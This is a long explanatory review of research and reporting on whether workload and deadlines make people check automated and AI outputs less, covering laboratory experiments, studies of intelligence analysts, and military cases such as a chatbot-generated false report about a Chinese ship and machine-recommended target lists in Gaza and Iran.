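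Daly also varied the load. Half of the people who received each briefing had about two and a half times as many aircraft to control and to fight as the other half, which made four groups of ten. Ninety per cent of those with few aircraft described the load as low, and 85 per cent of those with many described it as high. The computer recorded what share of the recommendations each person accepted, and everyone answered the trust questionnaire again at the end.

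| | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Few aircraft, no attack reported | 4.72 | 82% |
| Few aircraft, attack reported | 3.54 | 42% |
| Many aircraft, no attack reported | 4.90 | 84% |
| Many aircraft, attack reported | 3.38 | 62% |

The report of an attack lowered trust at both levels of load. It also halved use of the recommendations among people with few aircraft, but lowered it by only about a quarter among people with many. Dividing the fall in use by the fall in trust gives a rough measure of the link between them. Each point of lost trust went with a drop in use of 34 percentage points when the load was low and 15 when it was high.

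The busy participants accepted 50% more recommendations than the other warned group despite trusting the software slightly less, so regained confidence does not explain the increase. Trust and use can even move in opposite directions. In a later convoy-planning experiment with 126 people, which extended work by Lyons and Stokes, participants had to choose a route when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Their trust in the tool fell as their workload rose. A unit that used questionnaires to monitor its analysts' trust in a detector could therefore misjudge how they would use it during a crisis.

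The statistics support Daly's conclusion less firmly than the thesis states it. Daly compared the groups in pairs and found a significant 20-point difference in use between the two warned groups. But testing whether load changes the effect of a warning requires comparing the warning's effect at each load. The warning lowered use by 41 points with few aircraft and by 22 with many, a gap of 18 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The spread of scores in the thesis implies a standard error of about 9 points for that gap, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.055). The groups without a warning also accepted more than 80 per cent of recommendations at either load, so extra aircraft could not have raised their use much further.

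Across all 40 people, trust and use had a correlation of 0.68, though the questionnaire probably inflated it. People answered it just after the exercise, and its questions about their willingness to accept recommendations in risky and uncertain situations were close to what the computer was counting. The most direct way to test whether load weakened the link would be to calculate the correlation separately for each level of load, but the thesis gives only the overall figure.

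A more serious problem with treating the result as overreliance is that the recommendations were never corrupted, so participants had no errors caused by the attack to accept. Daly had wanted to alter information during the exercise, but the computers weren't powerful enough to run the simulation in the necessary mode. Participants could also have checked each recommendation against the map display, which the briefing said was working correctly. The log recorded which recommendations they accepted, but not whether they checked the map first.

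Accepting the recommendations may have been sensible, because a plan that is 15 per cent less effective can still be better than leaving half of one's aircraft idle while positioning the others by hand. The analysis covers trust and acceptance but doesn't compare how well the groups fought, so it doesn't show whether the busy participants made a mistake.

If the warning had been true, however, a heavier load would have increased the exposure to bad advice in two ways. If the number of recommendations rose in proportion to the number of aircraft, a busy participant would have received two and a half times as many and accepted a larger share of them. The participant would therefore have put about 3.7 times as many suspect recommendations into effect.

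Daly describes an earlier experiment by Fields that offers limited evidence about checking itself. Participants in a similar simulation could contact an independent source to verify suspicious information. The apparent attack made no difference to their behaviour, and some said they had been too busy to contact the source or had forgotten that they could. These explanations fit different theories, one about lack of time and the other about losing track of options. But they were recollections, and Fields had no comparison group with a lighter workload. Daly varied the workload partly because of these remarks.

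Daly published the work in 2004 as a journal article with David Biros, the thesis supervisor, and Gregg Gunsch, a committee member. Later researchers cite the article for the finding that a higher workload increases reliance on automation. The article and the thesis report on the same 40 people, so they should count as one experiment.

### Longer prescriptions and interrupted checks

The prescribing experiment with 120 medical students also tested load, with a quite different result. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports how many errors the students made. Each student prescribed for nine imaginary patients, and each patient's list of medicines included one that would have been dangerous for them. For three patients, the software gave a correct warning. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe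 one. For the other three, there was no warning software.

Some patients had three medicines and a short history, and others had eight medicines and almost three times as much information. In some of the short cases, a message interrupted the student while they were reading the drug reference. The student had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before returning to the prescription.

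| | Three medicines | Three medicines, interrupted | Eight medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, no software | 46% | 55% | 48% |
| Missed it when the software also missed it | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Followed the false alarm | 69% | 59% | 64% |

The faulty software raised the share of missed dangers by 33 percentage points for short lists and 27 points for long ones. If load had amplified overreliance, the rise would have been larger for long lists. The data rule out a large increase in overreliance, but not a small one. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 23 points less overreliance with long lists to 10 points more.

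The longer lists may not have put students under much strain. Without software, students missed about the same share of dangerous medicines in long and short cases. The only sign of greater difficulty was that they left out a particular safe medicine in 12.5 per cent of long cases, compared with 3.3 per cent of short ones. The students had no deadline and took longer over the long lists. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two levels was probably too small to test their hypothesis well.

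The interruption message appeared only while a student was looking at the drug reference, so it could not affect anyone who never began to check. In the cases without software, 36 of the 120 students did not trigger it, and the analysis excludes them. Interrupted students returned to a screen that still showed their half-finished order, which would have helped them remember what they had been doing. An analyst who leaves an image to answer the telephone may also return to an unchanged screen, or may find that the feed has moved on.

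The same researchers also looked for a link between errors and the mental effort that students experienced. Students who failed to notice the dangerous medicine had experienced a significantly lower load than those who noticed it, which is the opposite of what the usual theory predicts. The most likely reason is that checking takes effort, so students who left it to the software had less work to do and missed more. In their analysis of viewing times, Lyell and colleagues found that students checked less when they had the software, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the software was wrong. Reduced checking could also explain why workload ratings fell with reliable software in the flight simulation.

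These findings make it harder to study the effect of workload by asking analysts how busy they feel. If the analysts who report the least effort also miss the most machine errors, they may simply have stopped checking, and giving everyone more work would not necessarily make them more careful. To measure the effect of workload, researchers have to vary it themselves and see whether checking changes.

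Goddard and colleagues also found no such effect among general practitioners, who chose a prescription for each case, saw a computer's advice and chose again. According to Lyell and colleagues, harder cases made the doctors less accurate without advice but did not make them follow wrong advice more often. Switches from a right answer to a wrong one were rare, at 5.2 per cent of all cases according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). Unlike a crowded screen, a difficult case leaves the doctor with as much time and attention as before, and perhaps with more reason to use them.

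### After a night without sleep

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that people were more careful with an automated aid when short of sleep, although fatigue is another condition that ought to make them check less. Their participants supervised a simulated technical system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. At night, they were less inclined to accept the aid's diagnoses unchecked, but they did worse on a secondary task.

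The participants seem to have known that they were impaired and to have neglected a minor task to protect the important one. That would be harder for an analyst on a night shift who must also watch a second feed, answer messages and write a report, because someone is waiting for each. Volunteers who stay awake for one night in an experiment may also be more alert to the danger than people who are tired every week.

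### When disagreeing takes extra work

Some work falls on people only if they reject the machine's output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), since published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, reports an experiment on this with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

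Half of the participants could flag a wrong figure by marking it as incorrect. The other half also had to find the correct figure and type it in. Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as Beck and colleagues had predicted, but they also flagged fewer correct ones by mistake. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but it was about the same in both groups once the researchers allowed for differences in age, sex, attitudes and time spent. The extra work made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

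How far this matters depends on how often the machine is wrong. For example, if typing raised the acceptance of wrong figures by 3 percentage points, mistaken flags would have to fall by almost 9 points to produce the 2-point gain in accuracy. With the same two changes, analysts using the detector that gets 92 of 100 outputs right would reject about 8 fewer correct detections and accept about 0.25 more wrong ones per 100 outputs. The extra typing would then be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong detection did more than about 33 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, which it might if the error were a misidentified target.

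People may have flagged less for two reasons. Some may have noticed an error and let it pass to avoid the work, which is deliberate overreliance. Others may have suspected an error, looked for the correct figure to type in, and found that the AI was right, in which case having to type the figure made them check. The experiment can't separate the two because it recorded only people's final answers, not their earlier suspicions.

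Imagery software often has the same imbalance. An analyst can confirm a box with one key, but rejecting it may mean choosing another label, redrawing the outline or giving a reason. A backlog gives analysts more reason to avoid these extra steps. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge whether outputs are correct and another group repair the ones they flag, so that the judges gain nothing by agreeing. A smaller unit could get some of the same benefit by letting analysts flag an output immediately and explain why later.

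Knowledge mattered more than extra effort. Participants caught 82 per cent of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence, or because money cannot help someone recognise an error they do not understand.

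To test first impressions, the experiment also made the AI's first three figures all correct for some people and all wrong for others. This had no clear effect on how people handled the other seven. That seems to contradict the theory behind the flight simulation, that people settle on a view of the machine early. But three tables took only about three and a half minutes on average, whereas complacency in the flight simulation became pronounced after about 20 minutes of steady performance. People's existing attitudes had a stronger influence, and those who were sceptical of AI before the experiment caught more errors than those who favoured it.

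### Why the results disagree

The most obvious difference between these experiments is whether the work could wait.

| Experiment | Added burden | Could the work wait? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation | Two manual tasks | No | People missed more of the software's failures if its reliability was constant |
| Command post | More aircraft | No | People accepted more recommendations despite a warning |
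| Prescribing | Longer lists, interruptions | Yes | No measurable change in overreliance |
| Company reports | Typing a correction | Yes | People flagged fewer figures, both right and wrong |

In the flight simulation, a fault disappeared after ten seconds, so a participant who was looking at the joystick target during that time lost the chance to catch it. In the command post, enemy aircraft kept moving while the participant thought. The students writing prescriptions could read the reference for as long as they liked, and extra medicines only made the session longer. If this explanation is right, an analyst watching live video is at greater risk than one working through stored images, unless the stored images come with a deadline. The sleep-loss experiment also fits, because its participants could do worse on a secondary task to make time for checking.

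The company-report experiment shows that even when the work can wait, people may still change their behaviour if one answer takes more effort than the other. The answers also differed in effort at the command post, where a participant could accept every current recommendation with one menu command, but directing the same aircraft by hand took several actions for each. With two and a half times as many aircraft, accepting everything saved proportionally more work. Daly's result may therefore be due as much to the menu command as to any strain on the participants' attention, and it might have been weaker if they had had to accept recommendations one at a time.

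The difficulty of the check also matters, though less straightforwardly. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored automated systems for faults. Participants detected fewer faults when they had to read raw numbers and remember the safe limits for four kinds of measurement than when they watched gauges with the danger zones marked. People can easily fail at a check that relies on memory when other tasks compete for that memory. But if a check is so hard that people usually fail anyway, extra load can't make their performance much worse. The students missed almost half of the dangerous medicines even when they had no software to mislead them and no other task to distract them.

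Reliability has a similar double effect. Consistently reliable software made people complacent in the flight simulation, but in the command post, workload had almost no effect on people who believed the system was sound, who were already accepting more than four-fifths of its recommendations. Workload did affect people who had reason to doubt the system and would have acted on that doubt if they had fewer aircraft to manage. If that pattern holds for analysts, a heavy workload would do the most damage just after someone warns them that a detector has become unreliable, because that is when they would otherwise start checking.

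## Studies of working analysts under deadline and data overload

Most participants in the experiments were students or online volunteers, and few of their tasks lasted longer than half an hour. Professional analysts have years of practice, rules for handling sources, and readers who act on what they write. Researchers have rarely been able to watch them work. The public evidence is mainly one close observational study that predates current AI, a few interview projects, and essays by people in the profession.

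### Ten analysts and a failed rocket

In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) watched ten professional intelligence analysts, with 7 to 30 years of experience, investigate the loss of the first Ariane 5. This new European rocket exploded soon after lift-off on 4 June 1996, destroying the four Cluster scientific satellites. The analysts had to give a short spoken briefing on when the accident happened, why, and what its immediate effects were. Most had some related expertise, but none had been following this rocket.

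The analysts worked in sessions of three to four hours with about 2,000 documents, mostly press reports. About 60 per cent dealt with the accident, and the researchers classed nine as "high-profit", meaning especially relevant and informative. The software could search by keyword, sort results by date or relevance, and copy passages into a text file. The analysts thought aloud while two researchers took notes. The researchers later marked each briefing on 20 topics.

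The results cover only eight of the ten participants. One of the other two investigated a different satellite failure. The other would not finish without a printer because he was used to comparing printed documents side by side and marking the discrepancies on them. The study therefore lost a participant who insisted on checking slowly and carefully.

The remaining eight searched in much the same way. They added keywords or dates until the list of results looked manageable (22 to 419 documents), then chose from it by title and date. Each opened between 4 and 29 documents, less than 1.5 per cent of the collection, and based the briefing mainly on one to four of them.

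| | Relied on at least one high-profit document (4 analysts) | Relied on none (4 analysts) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 68–96 (average 78) | 24–44 (average 32) |
| Documents opened | 14–29 (average 22) | 4–12 (average 7) |
| High-profit documents opened | 2–5 | 0–2 |
| Inaccurate statements | None | 6 in total |

Three analysts made all six inaccurate statements. The fourth member of their group took only 27 minutes and made none, so a short analysis did not always produce errors. Still, the two groups did not overlap in time spent or documents opened. If eight people were split at random, the groups would separate this completely on either measure only about 3 per cent of the time.

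The analysts who finished sooner spent more time per document, about 4.5 minutes compared with 3.6 for the others. These figures are total minutes divided by documents opened, so they include time spent searching and taking notes. The faster finishers seem to have coped with time pressure by omission (opening fewer documents) rather than acceleration (reading faster).

It is less clear that the deadline caused the omission. The slowest analyst took 96 minutes of a session that lasted at least three hours. The instructions and briefing presumably took some of the remaining time, but the analysts seem to have stopped because they thought they had enough information. Patterson and colleagues considered nine other explanations for the difference between the groups, including search skill and knowledge of the subject, and concluded that the better group was simply more persistent.

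The less persistent analysts may have brought habits from jobs in which time is short. One analyst described having 24 hours to report everything known about a country's command structure. His search returned 42,000 documents, and he could scan about 15,000 in a day. Some participants may also have put less effort into the exercise than they would into real work. The study had no comparison group without a deadline, so it cannot separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of an unfamiliar subject and too many documents.

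### From a narrow search to a wrong statement

Narrowing a search can remove the best sources before anyone sees them. One analyst combined "1996", "European Space Agency", "satellite", "lost" and "rocket", and got 29 documents, none of them among the nine best ("high-profit") documents. Another got 22, including one of the nine. The other two analysts in the weaker group retrieved seven and eight of the nine, but one opened only two of these and the other opened none. They chose documents by title and date, which were poor guides to quality.

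The software also discouraged repeat searches, because a new search erased the record of which documents the analyst had opened and marked, along with the sorting and window arrangement. Some analysts said aloud that they should search for something specific but then didn't. Under the cost-benefit rule, these losses added to the effort of each check, and a better-designed tool could have reduced that effort without changing the deadline.

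The wrong statements had three sources. One source was assumptions that were not in any document the analyst had opened. For example, one analyst said that insurance would cover the lost satellites, as it often does, but these satellites were not insured.

Other statements repeated errors that had appeared in the press. One analyst, who opened seven documents, read a convincing but wrong technical explanation of why the rocket had swivelled. The last document he opened contradicted it, but by then he was trying to find out why testing had missed the software fault, and he gave no sign of noticing the conflict. He stopped reading because the remaining titles did not seem to offer anything new. Another analyst read the same wrong explanation but noticed that a second document contradicted it. He chose the correct version because it was more recent, came from a more authoritative source and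 was not a translation.

The third source of error was outdated information. The analyst who missed the conflict also reported that the Cluster programme was over, as a scientist on the project had said immediately after the accident. Seven months later, the press reported that all four satellites would be rebuilt, but he had not opened any of the documents with that news. Patterson and colleagues think that checking against two independent, authoritative sources would probably have prevented the first two kinds of error but not this one, because two early sources can agree and both be out of date.

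The analysts knew how to guard against such mistakes. They described printing documents and going through them repeatedly with highlighter pens, one theme at a time, to make sure that independent sources agreed. They did much less of this during the exercise, or none at all, and said they also tended to skip it at work when their workload was high. This is the most direct testimony from professional analysts that pressure reduces verification, and it is fairly credible because it reflects badly on them. But it does not show how often they skip the checks, and the software used in the exercise also made checking harder because it showed only one document at a time.

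### Why a search tool is a limited guide

The software in this study only searched and sorted. Its lists were a kind of machine output, and an analyst who treated one as complete could miss something important, just as an imagery analyst may overlook a vehicle with no box around it. But people wrote the wrong explanations of the accident and the software produced none, so the study cannot show whether analysts under pressure accept a machine's false findings.

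A current language model could process all 2,000 documents and might find the later news about the satellites, but it could also merge conflicting accounts into a single smooth paragraph. An analyst reading that paragraph would not see the date, the source or the sign that the text was translated, which led one analyst to the right answer, unless the model included them.

A better reason to apply the study to current systems is that its participants rarely worked from raw observations. Patterson and colleagues were surprised to find that they mostly compared other people's interpretations, which already combined the evidence with an explanation. Anyone checking a machine-written draft faces a similar task. Whether people are more or less critical of a machine's interpretation than of a journalist's is a separate question.

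Patterson and colleagues expected software to help find the best documents but doubted it would do so reliably, so they recommended designs that people could easily inspect and redirect. They also suggested reminders to search more widely, but warned that shorter deadlines might make the reminders ineffective.

### Interviews about speed and corroboration

More recently, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials about AI for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Two British intelligence bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, commissioned the work. The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented findings from an AI system about a threat to an election.

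The resulting report warns that corroborating AI outputs by hand could take long enough to cancel the time the AI saves. It also describes a risk, based on an interview with a government participant, that people will neglect alternative sources because an AI tool can return an expected and convenient answer much faster. These are informed concerns, but the researchers did not measure how often either problem occurs.

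Checking AI outputs could quickly use up the time that AI saves. Hughes and colleagues cite an American estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year. As a rough calculation, 45 days spread over 225 eight-hour working days is 96 minutes a day. If a check takes three minutes, 32 checks a day would use up all of that time. If an organisation has already filled the saved time with extra work, analysts have none of it left for checking.

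British analysts also have professional standards that can conflict. Their assessments must be rigorous, comprehensive and timely, among other things. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could breach the requirement to be comprehensive, since people cannot cover all the available data. Using AI without verifying its output could breach the requirement to be rigorous, and thorough verification could make the assessment late.

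The senior officials were more willing to trust a finding from AI when a source that did not involve AI supported it. This gives analysts a reason to look for such a source, which may offset some of the pressure not to check. But Hughes and colleagues note that officials in the exercise may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The project also excluded tactical and operational decisions, for which deadlines are often shortest.

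According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, an earlier report from the same institute, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), found that much depends on the analyst's expertise, and that anyone introducing these tools must understand the real working environment, because it affects how analysts handle the output. This is a reason not to generalise from one team to another, since a pause or a warning that works for people writing weekly assessments might fail on a night shift.

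*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, maps how the US Department of the Air Force makes sense of the information it collects. It recommends AI tools that fit into existing workflows and a plan to keep analysts from losing their skills. Loss of skill could make the effect of a deadline worse, because an analyst who is out of practice takes longer over each check or finds fewer errors, which makes checking less worthwhile when time is short.

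Designers may also build systems that give analysts the most machine output when analysts have the least time to check it. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) describes a future in which AI agents take over tasks when the workload becomes excessive and prepare draft reports for analysts to review. If agents write these drafts because analysts are overloaded, someone must still find time to review them. The survey's committee called for research on how to combine people and AI agents in this work.

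### What people in the profession argue

Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay in the CIA's professional journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that digital platforms reward speed and legibility, which gradually makes it harder for analysts to sustain deep understanding and to hold back when the evidence is thin. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, attributes this to unintended selection effects built into the platforms, and says the pressures rarely show up as immediate errors.

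Such selection could work through what colleagues notice. Suppose one analyst posts a clear two-line finding within ten minutes, while another spends an hour discovering that the evidence supports no firm conclusion. Colleagues read and reuse the first finding but see the second as a delay. After a year of this, both analysts may be writing two-line findings, even when they have an hour to spare.

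Edmondson's claim is broader than that people skip checks to meet deadlines. If he is right, checking would not recover when the queue clears, and extra staff alone would not restore it. His remedy is to have analysts explicitly choose what he calls their posture.

The argument is plausible, and it resembles the experimental finding that people keep hurrying after a time limit is removed. It is also hard to refute, because an absence of visible errors is consistent with both the claim and the view that nothing is wrong. A fair test would compare similar teams whose platforms reward different things and count how often their members open the underlying sources. Edmondson's experience as an insider makes the argument worth testing, but it cannot replace the test.

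*AI and Expertise*, another essay in the journal, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot observe a foreign missile site, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret it for them. This helps explain why an unchecked output matters more in intelligence than in many office jobs. If the analyst passes the task on to software and does not look at the result, the policymaker will probably assume that an expert has examined it.

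In a research note that the CIA (2026) published in the journal's June issue, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University writes that time pressure or a heavy workload may lead an analyst to accept AI-generated content uncritically. She presents no data on this and cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review on overreliance, so her agreement with the laboratory literature does not independently confirm it.

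Other commentators reject the idea that a fast pace must mean less rigour. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues that formal analytic standards suit US Army intelligence even at lower levels, where commanders prepare for imminent battles. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* predicts that validation and expert judgement will become more valuable as information moves faster. Both could be right about what analysts should do, but busy analysts may not do it; Patterson's participants dropped corroboration even though they valued it highly.

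### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment looks relevant to time pressure but did not measure its effect.

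Each round had a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing both the time limit and how much of the aircraft's features was hidden, and everyone did five easier rounds before five harder ones. They report no separate result for the time limit. Comparing early and late rounds would mix the effects of less time, a worse view and more practice.

The analysis of accepted errors also leaves out the harder rounds, because hidden features sometimes made the advice impossible to verify. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups did the same task under the same limits, so the comparison is evidence of a difference between them but does not show whether either would have done better with more time.

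### What observation and self-report can establish

Watching analysts work can reveal how an error happens. A score for the final briefing would not have shown that one analyst read the contradicting document while thinking about something else, or that another wasted a good search by choosing documents by their titles. Observation can also expose problems that experimenters had not thought to test, such as software that forgets which documents a person has read. But a study of eight people without a comparison group cannot show how common these errors are across the profession or isolate the effect of a deadline. Thinking aloud in front of two researchers may also make people more careful than usual.

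Interviews cover conditions that researchers cannot easily reproduce, such as months of backlog or a supervisor waiting for a report. They can also uncover reasons that a record of opened files would not contain, as when an analyst says, "I skipped the second source because I had no time."

However, people cannot report errors they never noticed. Every analyst in the rocket study missed some of the best documents without knowing it. Patterson and colleagues compare this with earlier research on legal analysts, who misjudged how much relevant material their searches had missed. Analysts may also have reasons to slant their answers, since admitting to unchecked work could harm a career and stressing their workload could help their unit get more staff.

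Interviews and observation make it credible that analysts sometimes skip checks when they are busy, but they cannot show how much more often this happens on busy days than on quiet ones, or how many wrong machine outputs get through as a result.

### Why there are no public logs

Researchers could use access logs to answer the first of those questions, but nobody outside the agencies has published figures on how often analysts open the data underneath a machine output. Secrecy is the obvious reason. Even *Studies in Intelligence*, the journal in which intelligence officers discuss their methods, is only partly public, and its *Unclassified Extracts* (2026) carries a notice that complete issues may remain classified. A detailed log would reveal what an agency was watching and which sources it had. Summary figures could also help an adversary learn when analysts were least likely to take a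 second look at a decoy.

The agencies themselves may not have suitable logs. In her June note, Pfaff asked how they could audit AI's influence on analysis, and recommended audit logs and reviews of cases where AI contributed to a mistake. Secure computer systems commonly record who opened a file, but linking each opened file to the detection or sentence the analyst was checking requires extra design, especially if the source is on a different network.

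An agency that had such records could publish a useful result without naming a target or a source. It would only have to report the share of machine outputs whose underlying data someone had opened, in busy periods and in quiet ones. If the true shares were 50 and 60 per cent, about 385 independent outputs from each kind of period would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Outputs handled by the same analyst are not fully independent, so the agency would need more, but a unit that clears hundreds of detections a day could still collect enough quickly.

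Busy periods also bring different material, which would complicate the comparison. During a crisis, analysts may check more often because the targets matter more, and this would hide an effect of workload. An agency could reduce this problem by comparing outputs of the same type and importance, or by planting known errors in the queue on both busy and quiet days. Planted errors would also show how many mistakes analysts miss, which a log of opened files cannot do.

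## Reports from military operations

Armed forces use machine outputs under deadlines, and because errors can kill people, journalists and official investigators sometimes reconstruct what happened. Four episodes help in judging whether pressure reduces checking: a false report about a Chinese ship, the Israeli target lists in Gaza, an American strike on an Iranian school, and a 2010 helicopter attack in Afghanistan in which no software had classified anything. The useful questions about each are how much time people had, who checked what, what went wrong, and whether the evidence shows that pressure was the cause. The last question is by far the hardest to answer, because people in a war are usually in a hurry whether or not they make a mistake.

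### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The story became public in September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

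Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence, and was wrong about what the ship was carrying. The analyst had AI write up this result in the usual format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found the chatbot's error and stopped the operation.

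Accounts differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. But in the CNN paragraphs reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), the analyst wrote the report, and unnamed "officials" found the mistake.

It is not publicly known how long the analyst spent on the report, whether there was a deadline, what else the analyst had to do that day, or what the analyst checked. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says only that the analyst missed the error. The analyst may never have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, which would clearly be a skipped check, or may have compared them but not known enough about the material to see the problem.

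The second use of AI probably made later checks less likely. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers would therefore have had little reason to recheck the sources, even if they had time.

According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), CNN's sources warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept AI-generated conclusions without enough verification. This was a general warning, not a finding about this analyst. Schuler also reports that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. An analyst who had plenty of time but was not required to open the underlying sources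 might have sent out the same report.

The check that worked came late, when time was probably shortest. This counts against the simple claim that people check less as a deadline approaches, but it fits the cost-benefit explanation. While the report was one of many in circulation, a mistake in it seemed to matter little to any one reader. Once troops were about to board a Chinese ship, a mistake could have started a war, so a second look was clearly worth the delay.

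### Target lists in Gaza

Israel has for years used software, including systems called Gospel and Lavender, to combine intelligence and recommend targets, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The most detailed account of how people checked Lavender's output comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in April 2024 in the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that at one stage it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

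One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, and handled dozens of people a day. The main check was whether the person was a man. The armed groups have few or no female fighters, so a woman's voice on the telephone meant the software had made a mistake. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

Such a check can catch only one kind of error. The officers said Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, such as when it marked a police officer, a militant's relative, or someone who now used a telephone that had belonged to a militant. Most of these people would have been men, so they would have passed the check. If the 10 per cent applied to the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake, though Abraham's sources did not say how many of those the military attacked.

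About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, staff also checked a random sample of several hundred names from the list by hand and found about 90 per cent correct, after which the army approved wide use of the system. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. Commanders who relied on the check therefore knew roughly how many mistakes they were accepting, but not which names outside the sample were wrong.

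The officers described a shortage of time. One said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, and that low-ranking militants did not justify the manpower. Others recalled superiors demanding more targets. But an individual officer's queue was probably not the whole explanation for the short approvals. Fifty approvals at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes, so unless other duties filled nearly all of the shift, an officer could have spent several times as long on each person.

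The officers also attributed the short checks to their experience with the system and to army policy. They had checked more carefully at first, but stopped doing so once the software seemed to be right most of the time, much as people in the flight simulation stopped watching gauges that reliable software was monitoring. Army policy required an officer to establish that a junior target was a man before approving the target, and that check takes only a few seconds.

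Comparing the war with earlier practice does not isolate the effect of pressure either. Before the war, according to Abraham's sources, officers had to follow a long procedure to approve an attack on an individual and cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior militant. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the number of targets rose sharply, but the army also began to treat junior members as individual targets and accepted more civilian deaths in each strike. Any of these changes could have shortened the checks.

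The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

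The two accounts disagree about what the software was for, but less about how people checked its outputs. A directive can require an independent examination even if officers under orders to produce more targets spend only 20 seconds on it. Neither side has published records of how long each approval took or which files were opened, which would help settle the matter. If the officers are right, Gaza is the clearest known case of people accepting machine outputs on a large scale with almost no checking. It is weaker evidence that pressure affected the officers' own judgement, because their commanders had set such a low standard for the check.

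The losses from a missed error also fell almost entirely on the men approved by mistake and their families. An organisation that gives little weight to those losses will consider 20 seconds enough even without a backlog.

### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began in late February 2026. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in a Washington Institute analysis that American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. It used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence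 from many sources.

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force. Each reviewer could have had longer than that to check a target, because many teams can work at the same time and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. The time reviewers spent on each target is not public.

One of the buildings hit in late February was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, reports a toll of at least 157 people, most of them students. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

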